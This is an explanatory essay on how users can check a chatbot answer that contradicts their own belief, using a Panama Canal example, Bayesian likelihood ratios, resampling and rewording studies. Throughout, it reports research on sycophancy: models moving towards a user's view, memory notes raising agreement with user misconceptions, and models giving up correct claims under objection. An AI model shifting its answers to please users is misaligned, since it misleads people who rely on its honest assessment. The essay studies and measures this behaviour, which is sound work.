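# Testing an AI that disagrees with you by re-asking, demanding reasons and pushing back

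## The disagreement, and when a probe's result is evidence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that developers train on huge collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. On many subjects, their answers are right more often than those of the people who consult them, but they are still sometimes wrong. When an answer contradicts what a user already believed, the user can easily test it by asking again in a new conversation, rewording the question, asking for reasons, or telling the model that it is wrong. Each of these is a probe, meaning anything a user does after an AI's answer to find out whether that answer is right. The results of probes are hard to interpret. Some models drop a correct answer when a user objects, and a fluent explanation can persuade people of something false, so either exchange can reassure a user without good reason.

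Suppose a user and a model disagree about whether the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is further east than the Atlantic end. The user says no, reasoning that the Pacific lies west of the Americas, so a ship crossing to it should travel west. The model answers yes. An atlas would show that the model is right, because the isthmus curves there and the canal runs from north-west to south-east. But the user has no atlas open, and many of the questions people bring to a chatbot can't be checked that quickly. The user has only two answers to a yes or no question, exactly one of which is right.

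### Where the model's answer comes from

A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a score for every candidate in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The software then draws one candidate at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "Yes" has a score of 2.0, "No" has 0.6, and nothing else comes close. "Yes" is then about 4 times as likely as "No" (e to the power 1.4), so it comes out in roughly 80% of draws and "No" in 20%, but the user sees only one draw. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and each word of that reasoning is also drawn at random.

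The 80% is how often the model would answer "Yes". It may differ from the chance that "Yes" is true, because a model can give a false answer nearly every time. The percentage also depends on the temperature, a setting by which the software divides the scores before applying the formula. At a temperature of 0.2, the same two scores would produce "Yes" in 99.9% of draws.

After training a model on text, developers ask people to compare replies and pick the better one, then train the model further towards the kind of reply these raters prefer. If raters like hearing that they are right, this can teach sycophancy, a model's tendency to move towards the user's view further than the evidence warrants. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed one collection of ratings and found that raters somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that they also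 favoured truthful replies. Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in the same family of ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a newer collection from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's claim was valid. It is still unclear how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from the ratings, since the evidence is, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), mostly observational. Even so, the model's reaction to the canal user's objection may reflect a trained leaning towards agreement as well as the merits of the objection.

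A model works only from its training and its current input, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the app adds, such as search results. By itself, it carries nothing from one conversation to the next, so a user can start a fresh conversation, meaning a new session whose input includes neither the model's earlier answer nor the user's view.

Opening a new chat may not keep a user's opinion out of the conversation, because many apps save notes about their users and insert them into later chats. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) staged conversations in which a user voiced a misconception, passed them through three commercial memory systems, and then asked models about the misconception. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly with no history switched to the user's wrong answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2,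 on moral dilemmas with widely agreed answers, the rate was 5.7% when the input included the whole earlier conversation and between 18% and 41% when it included only the memory system's notes. On science and medical questions, which are closer to the canal case, the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. This is probably because the notes are compressed in a way that keeps the user's claim and loses the correction that followed. The study tested add-on products, so its figures may not apply to the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude, but the problem is not limited to those products. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes the same failure in personal agents that write a user's claim into a profile file and rely on it in a later chat. A profile can also increase agreement without stating the disputed claim. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that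 placing a matching description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

So starting a fresh conversation usually takes a deliberate step. According to OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, even a temporary chat can draw on stored memories and the user's standing instructions unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. The user can't change this choice once the conversation has begun. Anthropic explains that Claude users can switch memory off for a single conversation before sending anything.

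### How a colleague differs

A user can ask a model the canal question in twenty fresh conversations and see how much the twenty separate answers vary. Asking a colleague who knows some geography twenty times would yield only one opinion, because the colleague would remember the first reply and repeat it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this difference. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and recorded each answer and the probability the model assigned to it. Then they asked again, either leaving the first answer visible or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also included made-up advice, presented as coming from another model, which agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. Averaged over all three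 kinds of advice, Gemma switched answers in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With blank advice and the first answer visible, it never switched. A model's steadiness within a single conversation is therefore partly an effect of having its earlier answer in the input. Gemma 3 is an old and small model, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones, but their input also includes the earlier answer when a user questions them twice in the same chat.

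Models often apologise for a claim without giving it up, whereas a colleague who says "sorry, you're right" has normally conceded. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, ran 14 models through 2,310 staged challenges and classified the 32,340 replies. The models validated the user, by apologising, praising or aligning themselves with the objection, in 85% of replies, yet they maintained the original claim in 65%. Of the replies with an explicit apology, 59% left the claim standing, so a user who judges such a reply by its tone will often wrongly conclude that the model has given up its claim.

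An AI also lacks the hesitation that an unsure colleague tends to show, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts among the reasons an AI's errors are hard to notice. Re-asking the question in fresh conversations partly makes up for this, because answers that vary are a sign of doubt that no colleague could provide.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model is better compared to a person or to a measuring device. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a critic of the comparison with human experts. They argue that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". Probing fits that position rather well, because asking the canal question ten times treats the model like a thermometer being read repeatedly, and asking it why treats it like a geographer.

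### Judging an expert without being one

The general problem is older than chatbots. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other when the novice lacks the knowledge to settle the matter directly. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. Goldman thought the novice could do somewhat better, and listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people able to judge expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

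Track records may be the best of the five, in Goldman's view, because a novice can check them without becoming an expert. Hardly anyone today can work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see whether a forecast was right. A forecaster who keeps being right evidently knows something about eclipses. Testing an AI model on questions with known answers also produces a track record, such as "right on 90% of questions of this kind", and that record exists before the user runs any probes.

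Probes supply other kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. Asking for reasons produces arguments, which a novice can often judge only indirectly, and asking again produces a kind of agreement. Unlike Goldman's novice, the canal user has an opinion and is one of the two parties to the dispute.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts Goldman's criteria but denies that novices can apply them well enough when it matters. A skilled debater with a bad case can out-argue a real expert. Agreement counts only to the extent that the parties are suitably independent, and judging that takes knowledge of the field, because scientists rely on one another all the time, mostly for good reasons. Levy argues that people in practice use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which helps only those who already trusted the right sources.

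The objection has force against anyone who hopes to judge a model's reliability from the chat alone. The user can't tell from the chat whether a second "yes" is independent of whatever produced the first. But researchers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and count how often each reaction follows a right answer and how often it follows a wrong one. A user who relies on those counts is trusting the researchers, as Levy describes, which is easier than learning the geography of Panama.

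Suppose the user accepts that the model is more reliable than they are. They must still decide what to do with their own reason, that the Pacific lies west of the Americas. Lange contrasts two positions. Under AI Preemptionism, the output of an AI with recognised authority in a domain replaces the user's own reasons. Under what Lange calls Total Evidence deference, the user considers the output alongside those reasons and gives it a great deal of weight.

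The argument for replacing one's own judgement with the source's is that blending the two reduces accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time and blends their judgement with that of a source that is right 90% of the time will be right less often than the source, unless they can tell when the source is wrong. Lange objects that the source may have missed something the user knows, and that a user who has discarded all their own reasons cannot notice the omission. Lange would have the user defer by default, except when the question lies outside the domain in which tests have established the AI's reliability, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

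On the first of these positions, probing has little use. The user should answer "yes" without demanding reasons or arguing, because doing so could only bring back considerations that the verdict has already displaced. Even a strict preemptionist needs to know what the verdict is, though, and one reply may not settle that when a model draws its answers from a distribution. Asking again in a few fresh conversations would help establish the verdict without reviving any of the user's own reasons. If the user instead weighs the total evidence, probing is worthwhile whenever a possible result would shift the balance, which is much more often. Lange mentions prompting the AI for an updated assessment as one way to bring in a neglected reason. But the model may then change its answer because the user objected, regardless of how good the reason was.

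### What a result does to the odds

Arithmetic shows whether a result should shift the balance, and how far. Suppose that on questions like the one about the canal, the model is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 such questions, both are right on 63 (0.9 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 3 (0.1 × 0.3). They disagree on the other 34, where the model is right on 27 (0.9 × 0.3) and the user on 7 (0.1 × 0.7). When they disagree, the model therefore has a 79% chance of being right (27/34), which is odds of 27 to 7, or about 3.9 to 1. The chance is below 90% because the user's disagreement is itself evidence that the model is wrong.

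Independence is the weakest assumption here, since a question that misleads people may well mislead a model that has learned from their writing. Such shared errors raise the odds that the model is right when the two disagree. If both were wrong on 6 questions in 100 instead of 3, the model would be right in 24 disagreements and the user in 4. As long as the model is right on 90% of questions and the user on 70%, the odds in the model's favour cannot drop below 3 to 1, which is their value if the two never err together. The odds depend far more on those two percentages. A canal pilot who is also right on 90% of such questions faces even odds and has no reason to defer to the model.

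A probe's result changes these odds. Take 340 disagreements, with the model right in 270 and wrong in 70, and imagine a result that turns up in 60% of the cases where the model is right and in 20% of those where it is wrong. (The two rates are invented.) It then turns up 162 times with a right answer and 14 times with a wrong one. A user who gets this result is in one of those 176 cases, and in 92% of them the model is right. The odds have gone from 270 to 70 up to 162 to 14. They have tripled, because 60% is three times 20%. The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

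**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior and posterior odds are the odds, before and after the probe, that the AI's answer is right. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the probe's result if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. For the canal disagreement, the calculation is as follows.

| Likelihood ratio of the result | Odds that the AI is right | Probability that the AI is right |
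|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 to 7 (11.6 to 1) | 92% |
| 1 | 27 to 7 (3.9 to 1) | 79% |
| 1/3 | 9 to 7 (1.3 to 1) | 56% |

Even after a result three times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one, the model is still more likely to be right than the user. A likelihood ratio of 7/27, or about 0.26, would make the two equally likely to be right, so the user is justified in keeping "no" only if the ratio is lower than that. Weaker results can still affect what the user does next. If the model has a 56% chance of being right, it makes sense to find an atlas, but at 92% it may not.

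If the ratio is 1, the user learns nothing from the probe, however convincing the result sounds. Suppose a model replies "Yes, I am sure" in 95% of the cases where it is right and in 95% of those where it is wrong. Keeping only the cases with that reply drops 5% of each group, so the model is still right in 79% of those that remain. Goldman used the same ratio to show when additional experts add nothing. A guru's devoted followers all hold the guru's opinion, so counting them does not make it more probable. This is true even if followers sometimes disagree, as long as each is as likely to side with the guru when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

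The rule also means that if getting a result raises a user's confidence, failing to get that result must lower their confidence. If a result has rates of 60% and 20%, its absence has rates of 40% and 80%, a ratio of 1/2, so a user at 79% who doesn't get the result should drop to 66%. A user who counts it in the model's favour when the model stands firm, but dismisses a reversal as politeness, can only become more confident, so the probe isn't testing the model's answer.

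The user cannot leave this arithmetic to the model either. Kumaran and colleagues used the same rule to calculate how far Gemma's confidence should move when it received advice. Under the rule, a reasoner who is 79% confident should drop to 62% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have after contrary advice, and 1.1 times as far after supportive advice.

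To apply the rule to a probe, the user needs to know how often the probe produces a given result when the AI's answer is right and how often it does when the answer is wrong. An overall rate is not enough. In the replies that Alnasser and colleagues collected, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim 0.8% of the time and the small DeepSeek 7B 40% of the time, but those figures do not separate true claims from false ones. If DeepSeek 7B gave up both kinds 40% of the time, its reversal on the canal would leave the chance that its first answer was right at 79%. If it gave up 10% of its true claims and 70% of its false ones, the same reversal would lower that chance to 36%.

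## Asking the same question again

The easiest test is resampling, which means asking the same model the same question several times, in fresh conversations, and comparing the answers. The share that match the most common answer is the agreement rate, which research papers call self-consistency. A low rate is a good reason to doubt an answer. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so a high rate is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

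### Collecting and counting the answers

To resample the canal question, the user opens ten new chats with memory switched off and pastes the same words into each, leaving out the model's first answer and their own view. Asking the model to start over in the old chat is a poor substitute. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared ways to undo the influence of a false claim a user had pressed earlier in a conversation. Deleting the conversation restored the model's usual behaviour in all 14 combinations of model and question set. An ordinary request to reset and a message withdrawing the claim each restored it in only 2.

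The user then groups the ten replies by meaning. "Yes", "Yes, the Pacific entrance is further east" and "Correct, because the isthmus curves" count as the same answer. Grouping replies to open questions takes more judgement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was inconsistent about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave the full date and others only the year, and the grouping software treated these as different answers, although they did not conflict.

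If eight of the canal replies say yes and two say no, the agreement rate is 80%. With only two possible answers, the rate can't fall below 50%, and ten tosses of a fair coin would give 62% on average. A rate of 60% on a yes or no question is therefore about what guessing would produce.

### Why the value of further samples runs out

The ten replies are random draws from the model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and the agreement rate estimates the probability of the most likely answer. If the model answers "yes" 80% of the time, the share of yeses will typically be off by about 13 percentage points in ten draws and about 4 in a hundred. (The typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of draws.) The same model would answer "yes" five times in a row in 33% of attempts, so a short unanimous run doesn't prove that a model never answers "no".

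More samples fix this problem, but they only give the user a more exact estimate of how often the model says "yes". In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) compared the agreement rate with the share of answers that were right. With ten samples per question, the two differed by an average of 24 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-8B on trivia, and by 22 points for GPT-4.1 on a harder set of factual questions. Raising the number of samples to 100 for Qwen3-8B made almost no difference.

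Polling several independent advisers can be more reliable than asking one, but sampling one model repeatedly may not be. If 11 advisers work independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time, because six or more are seldom wrong on the same question. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. But if a model's usual answer is right on 70% of questions and it gives that answer nearly every time, then nearly all of 11 samples will be wrong together on the other 30%. The majority will still be right on only 70% of questions, even with 11,000 samples.

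Real models fall between these two cases. When a model gives the right answer to a question in 70% of draws, the draws behave like the advisers, and a majority of 11 is right 92% of the time. But if the right answer to a yes or no question comes up in only 40% of draws, a majority of 11 is right 25% of the time, which is worse than a single draw. The user can't tell which kind of question they have asked. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. By their formula, a unanimous verdict from 11 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be wrong less than once in 10,000 such verdicts. The model that always repeats itself is also unanimous, but it is wrong 30% of the time.

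Goldman's argument about a guru's followers also applies to repeated answers from a model. When two sources agree, their joint likelihood ratio is the first source's ratio multiplied by a second ratio: the probability that the second source agrees if the first is right, divided by the probability that it agrees if the first is wrong. A second "yes" from the model therefore adds support only to the extent that the model is more likely to repeat a true answer than a false one.

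How much more often right answers recur than wrong ones depends on the kind of error. A systematic error is a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time, whereas a varying error changes from sample to sample. In the canal disagreement, the odds were 27 to 7 that the model was right. Suppose that right answers always recur. Suppose also that 4 of the 7 wrong answers are systematic errors that always recur, and the other 3 are varying errors that recur half the time. This split is invented, but measurements described below suggest something close to it. The table shows which cases remain after a run of matching answers.

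| Further answers that all match the first | Right cases left | Wrong cases left | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| 1 | 27 | 5.5 | 83% |
| 2 | 27 | 4.75 | 85% |
| 5 | 27 | 4.1 | 87% |
| 100 | 27 | 4 | 87% |

The first few repetitions remove most of the errors that vary between samples. Any wrong answers that remain come from systematic errors, which new samples will repeat, so further agreement adds no independent evidence that the answer is right.

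### Semantic entropy and the errors it misses

Farquhar and his co-workers turned resampling into an automatic error detector. Their method draws ten answers and uses a language model to test each pair for mutual entailment: if each answer implies the other, both go into the same group. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

**semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ**

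Here pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. With natural logarithms, ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, an eight-to-two split gives 0.50, and five groups of two give 1.61. Grouping answers by meaning instead of exact wording keeps "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as disagreement.

Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed on exact wordings scored 0.69. The models are old now, but the method is still a standard reference point. It was designed to detect confabulations, the researchers' term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named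 the right variant and sometimes a different one. The researchers said the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, such as when it has learned a common misconception.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. For the model Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at telling varying errors from right answers and 0.46 for self-consistent errors. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing. This can happen because self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary a little, so the detector rates the wrong answers as safer.

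Larger models made fewer varying errors in these tests, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, resampling will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training text may be one cause, but they didn't test this. A user who shared such a misconception, though, wouldn't disagree with the model.

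### Ding's audit

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well the agreement rate predicts accuracy, using 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant made one of three comparisons: the smallest model (nano) against the middle one (mini), mini answering directly against mini reasoning step by step, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. They collected 50 answers to each question in each condition.

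For every set of 50, Ding recorded the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation between the two (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. A wrong answer can be any of about a thousand numbers on AIME but only one of three options on GPQA, which probably makes agreement less informative on multiple-choice questions, and less still on a yes or no question like the one about the canal.

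The full GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA, with at least 80% of the answers matching in 77% of its sets. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement sets and in 52% of all its GPQA sets, so selecting for agreement lowered the error rate by only 4 percentage points. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, it lowered the error rate by 14 points, from 42% to 28%. The reasoning prompt explains only part of the difference, since the reduction was still between 6 and 12 points when mini answered directly. Ding suggests that later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on a single answer without making that answer more accurate, but did not test this.

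Many of the confident errors were systematic. On 28% of the GPQA questions used, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they had written their own prompts. Some of these errors may be due to faults in the questions, a minority of which looked ambiguous or had the wrong answer listed as correct.

Agreement on a multiple-choice question can also come from the order of the options. Ding tested this by shuffling the options of 48 GPQA questions. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and the full model's from 46% to 39%, though with so few questions these figures are imprecise. Mini's most common answer kept the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the full model. Both models picked option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, rather than the 25% expected from an even spread. Asking again with the options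 in the same order repeats this kind of bias in every sample, which is one reason to vary the form of the question as well.

A smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, had similar results. Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 42% overall. High agreement was a much better sign of a correct answer for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, whose high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time, compared with 37% overall. Ding could not control the temperature in this check, and the participants in the main study had not recorded the exact version of each OpenAI model they used. In a repeat with fixed versions of mini and GPT-4.1, the larger model again had higher agreement, with no difference in accuracy.

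### Models that reason before answering

The OpenAI models in Ding's study had no built-in reasoning stage. Writing out a long chain of reasoning could make resampling more informative, because each sample works through the problem afresh, or less informative, because every chain might arrive at the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested which happens using two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. The full study covered eight models and 1,171 problems, with eight answers per problem.

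In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller Qwen3 on GPQA, the probability rose from 65% to 77%. But the share of problems with fewer than half of the answers right fell from 37% to 14% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Reasoning therefore makes a model's answer more likely to be right, but makes the remaining errors harder to catch by asking again.

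Tests of more recent models also find many confident errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They compared the original answer to each question with the answers to three variants, drawn from ten kinds. These included reordered options, translations and repeats with a different instruction on how to reason, so the study measured more than the effect of resampling. The models were right in 91% of the 23,170 comparisons. Of their 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. That proportion is close to the one in the invented example, where four of the seven errors were systematic.

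Two other studies also found that models can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to recent language models eight times with the options in different orders. Of the answers that stayed the same all eight times, between 18% and 22% were wrong. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and scored how stable each answer was under repeated sampling, with 100 meaning every sample matched. The average was 94.9 for right answers and 87.8 for wrong answers that could have led to serious harm. That difference is too small for a doctor to rely on in a single case.

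Under Goldman's condition, a second model's agreement adds evidence if that model could have avoided the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the questions that produced self-consistent errors in one 2024 model also did so in a model from another company. But Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as independent failures would produce. A second model's answer is therefore better evidence than an eleventh sample from the first, but weaker evidence than an independent adviser's answer would be.

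### Finding a doubtful answer and repairing it

If the canal answers split six to four, the user learns that the model's answer is doubtful, but more sampling won't necessarily produce a better one. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) separates three uses of an agreement score: ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, withholding the doubtful ones, and replacing them with better ones. A score that works for ranking answers may not work for replacing them.

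Low agreement can be good at identifying doubtful answers even when replacing them with new samples doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose it flags 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong and 40 right, and a new sample replaces each one. If the new samples correct 10 of the wrong answers but replace 10 of the right ones with wrong answers, accuracy stays the same. Withholding all 100 would improve the accuracy of the remaining answers but leave those 100 questions unanswered.

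Sethi observed an extreme case with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had to complete tasks in a simulated household. Sethi scored each action the model proposed by the share of three reworded prompts that reproduced it, and a low score triggered a new sample. The scores separated successful attempts from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But the model succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks with the checks as without them, and in a longer run the checks used over four times as many model calls. The experiment was small, and a follow-up with a larger model was inconclusive because that model got only 4 of 60 arithmetic problems wrong, too few for even a perfect repair method to reach statistical significance.

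Taking the most common of several answers sometimes corrects errors. In Althoubi's study, a majority of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors that single answers made on one set of mathematics problems, and between 9% and 16% on the other sets. In the radiology study, the effect of voting was under one percentage point. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one but the user happened to get a different one. It can't correct a systematic error, and starting over doesn't either. In Tran (2026), *Not One Belief*, a fresh chat corrected none of 81 errors that had survived one repetition of the question.

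### What low and high agreement license

The figures from Ding and from Zhang and colleagues are detailed enough to calculate likelihood ratios. In the table, agreement (or a consistency score) of at least 80% counts as high and anything lower as low. The last two columns apply each ratio to the canal disagreement, where the model began with a 79% chance of being right.

| Models and questions | Wrong overall | Wrong at high agreement | Likelihood ratio, high | Likelihood ratio, low | Canal answer right after high | Canal answer right after low |
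|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA (Ding) | 52% | 48% | 1.2 | 0.57 | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, GPQA (Ding) | 42% | 28% | 1.9 | 0.44 | 88% | 63% |
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance (Zhang and colleagues) | 9% | 6% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 86% | 42% |

These ratios would differ for other questions and models, and the finance figures come from varying the question as well as repeating it. Still, in every row low agreement shifts the odds further than high agreement does. Right answers usually come with high agreement, but so do many wrong ones, so high agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Low agreement is rarer and occurs mainly with wrong answers or difficult questions.

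Low agreement among the model's answers is a good reason to check an atlas, but it doesn't by itself show that the most common answer is false. In the finance study, two thirds of the low-consistency answers were right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will disagree with the majority in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. The user's "no" would be more probable than the model's "yes" only in the last row of the table. On an open-ended question, doubt about the model's answer gives even less support to the user's, since a third answer may be right.

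High agreement justifies a small increase in confidence, from 79% to between 82% and 88% on these figures. For a minor question, that may be enough to accept the answer. High agreement is also a reason to stop resampling. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as a consensus had formed took about 20 samples on average instead of 50 and gave the same error rate. A user who types the question by hand might reasonably stop after five matching answers. If the user needs more certainty, the next check has to be one that could expose a systematic error, such as rewording the question, looking up a reason the AI gave, or consulting a map of Panama.

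## Asking in a different form

Repeating a question exposes only the errors that vary from sample to sample. A systematic error can come from the question's wording, such as a misleading phrase or a hint of the user's opinion, and will then recur each time the user pastes in the same words. Rewording the question can remove the cause, which may change the answer. If the model has instead learned something false about Panama, it will probably repeat the mistake however the user phrases the question.

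Each new version of the question belongs in its own fresh conversation, where the model can't match its earlier answer.

### Rewording the question

The question "Is the Pacific end of the Panama Canal further east than the Atlantic end?" could be rephrased as "Which end of the Panama Canal has the more easterly longitude?" A reliable model would pick the same end both times. If the answers conflict, the model's answer depends on the wording, and one of them must be wrong.

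In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for ways to test models on questions that nobody can grade yet. They asked GPT-4 104 questions about the probability of future events, such as Cavendish bananas falling below half of world banana exports by 2035, and phrased each question several ways. For 12.5% of the questions, the forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points between phrasings. They then asked identical questions four times to see how much of this was chance. Random variation explained less than a fifth of the large differences, so asking again in the same words would have missed most of them. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

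The effect of rewording also depends on which words the user changes. In the same study, an older model predicted whether court cases involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed the prediction, and did so only when the model's estimate was already close to 50%. But rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A chatbot user can't see those weights, but "further east" is a better phrase to reword than "Panama Canal".

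### Removing or reversing the user's view

Suppose the user had first typed, "The Pacific end is further west, right?" A reliable model would give the same answer about the canal with or without that hint. If the answer changes when the user asks neutrally, the user's view, or the way they expressed it, was influencing the model.

With recent models, a hint can make agreement less likely. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 45 models in July and extended the study to 106 by October. The models advised on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take, each with two defensible options. Parikh asked about each option four times, in separate conversations, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as a reply. A model that consistently preferred one option would therefore say yes half the time. Parikh worded each question three ways and put each wording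 as a neutral question, as a statement ending in "right?" and as a statement ending in "maybe?". The table gives the average share of yes answers.

| Neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?", with the alternative unnamed | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| "Is Luna the better choice?", with both names given | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

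In every wording, nearly all the models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Part of that gap may be a difference in meaning, since "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" could mean only that Luna might be better. In the neutral column, "Should I go with Luna?" and "Is Luna the better choice?" also differ in meaning despite looking like paraphrases, because a name can be good enough without being the better one. A user who gets different answers to two versions of a question should check that both mean the same thing.

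The effect of "right?" also changed between generations of models. In the first wording, it raised agreement by 4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Claude models, the effect went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Sonnet 5.5. Of the six model families Parikh tracked, all but DeepSeek moved in this direction, though not smoothly. The trend was weaker when the question named both options. It disappeared in the third wording, where "right?" lowered agreement in old and new models alike. Newer models are also more capable, so the study can't separate the effect of a model's generation from that of its capability.

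The newer models' resistance seems to be a reaction to how the sentence is phrased. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral case, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less when the user added "right?" and 48 points more when the user announced a decision. These decisions have no correct answer, and a "no" may have been a refusal to choose, so the figures may not apply to questions about geography. They do suggest that a model's "no" to "The Pacific end is further west, right?" could be partly a reaction to the "right?", which the neutral question leaves out.

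Reversing the hint is a more sensitive test than removing it, because it compares two opposite pushes. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added opposite remarks to the same question, such as "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case", and compared the answers. Their score is:

**S = log₁₀(p₊ / p₋)**

Here p₊ is the share of questions on which the model gives a chosen reference answer, such as "yes", when the user's remark favours that answer, and p₋ is the share when the remark opposes it. A tiny constant added to both shares prevents division by zero. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time after a favourable remark and 40% after an unfavourable one scores 0.30. A score of zero means the direction of the remark made no difference, and a negative score means the model's answers shifted away from the user's view.

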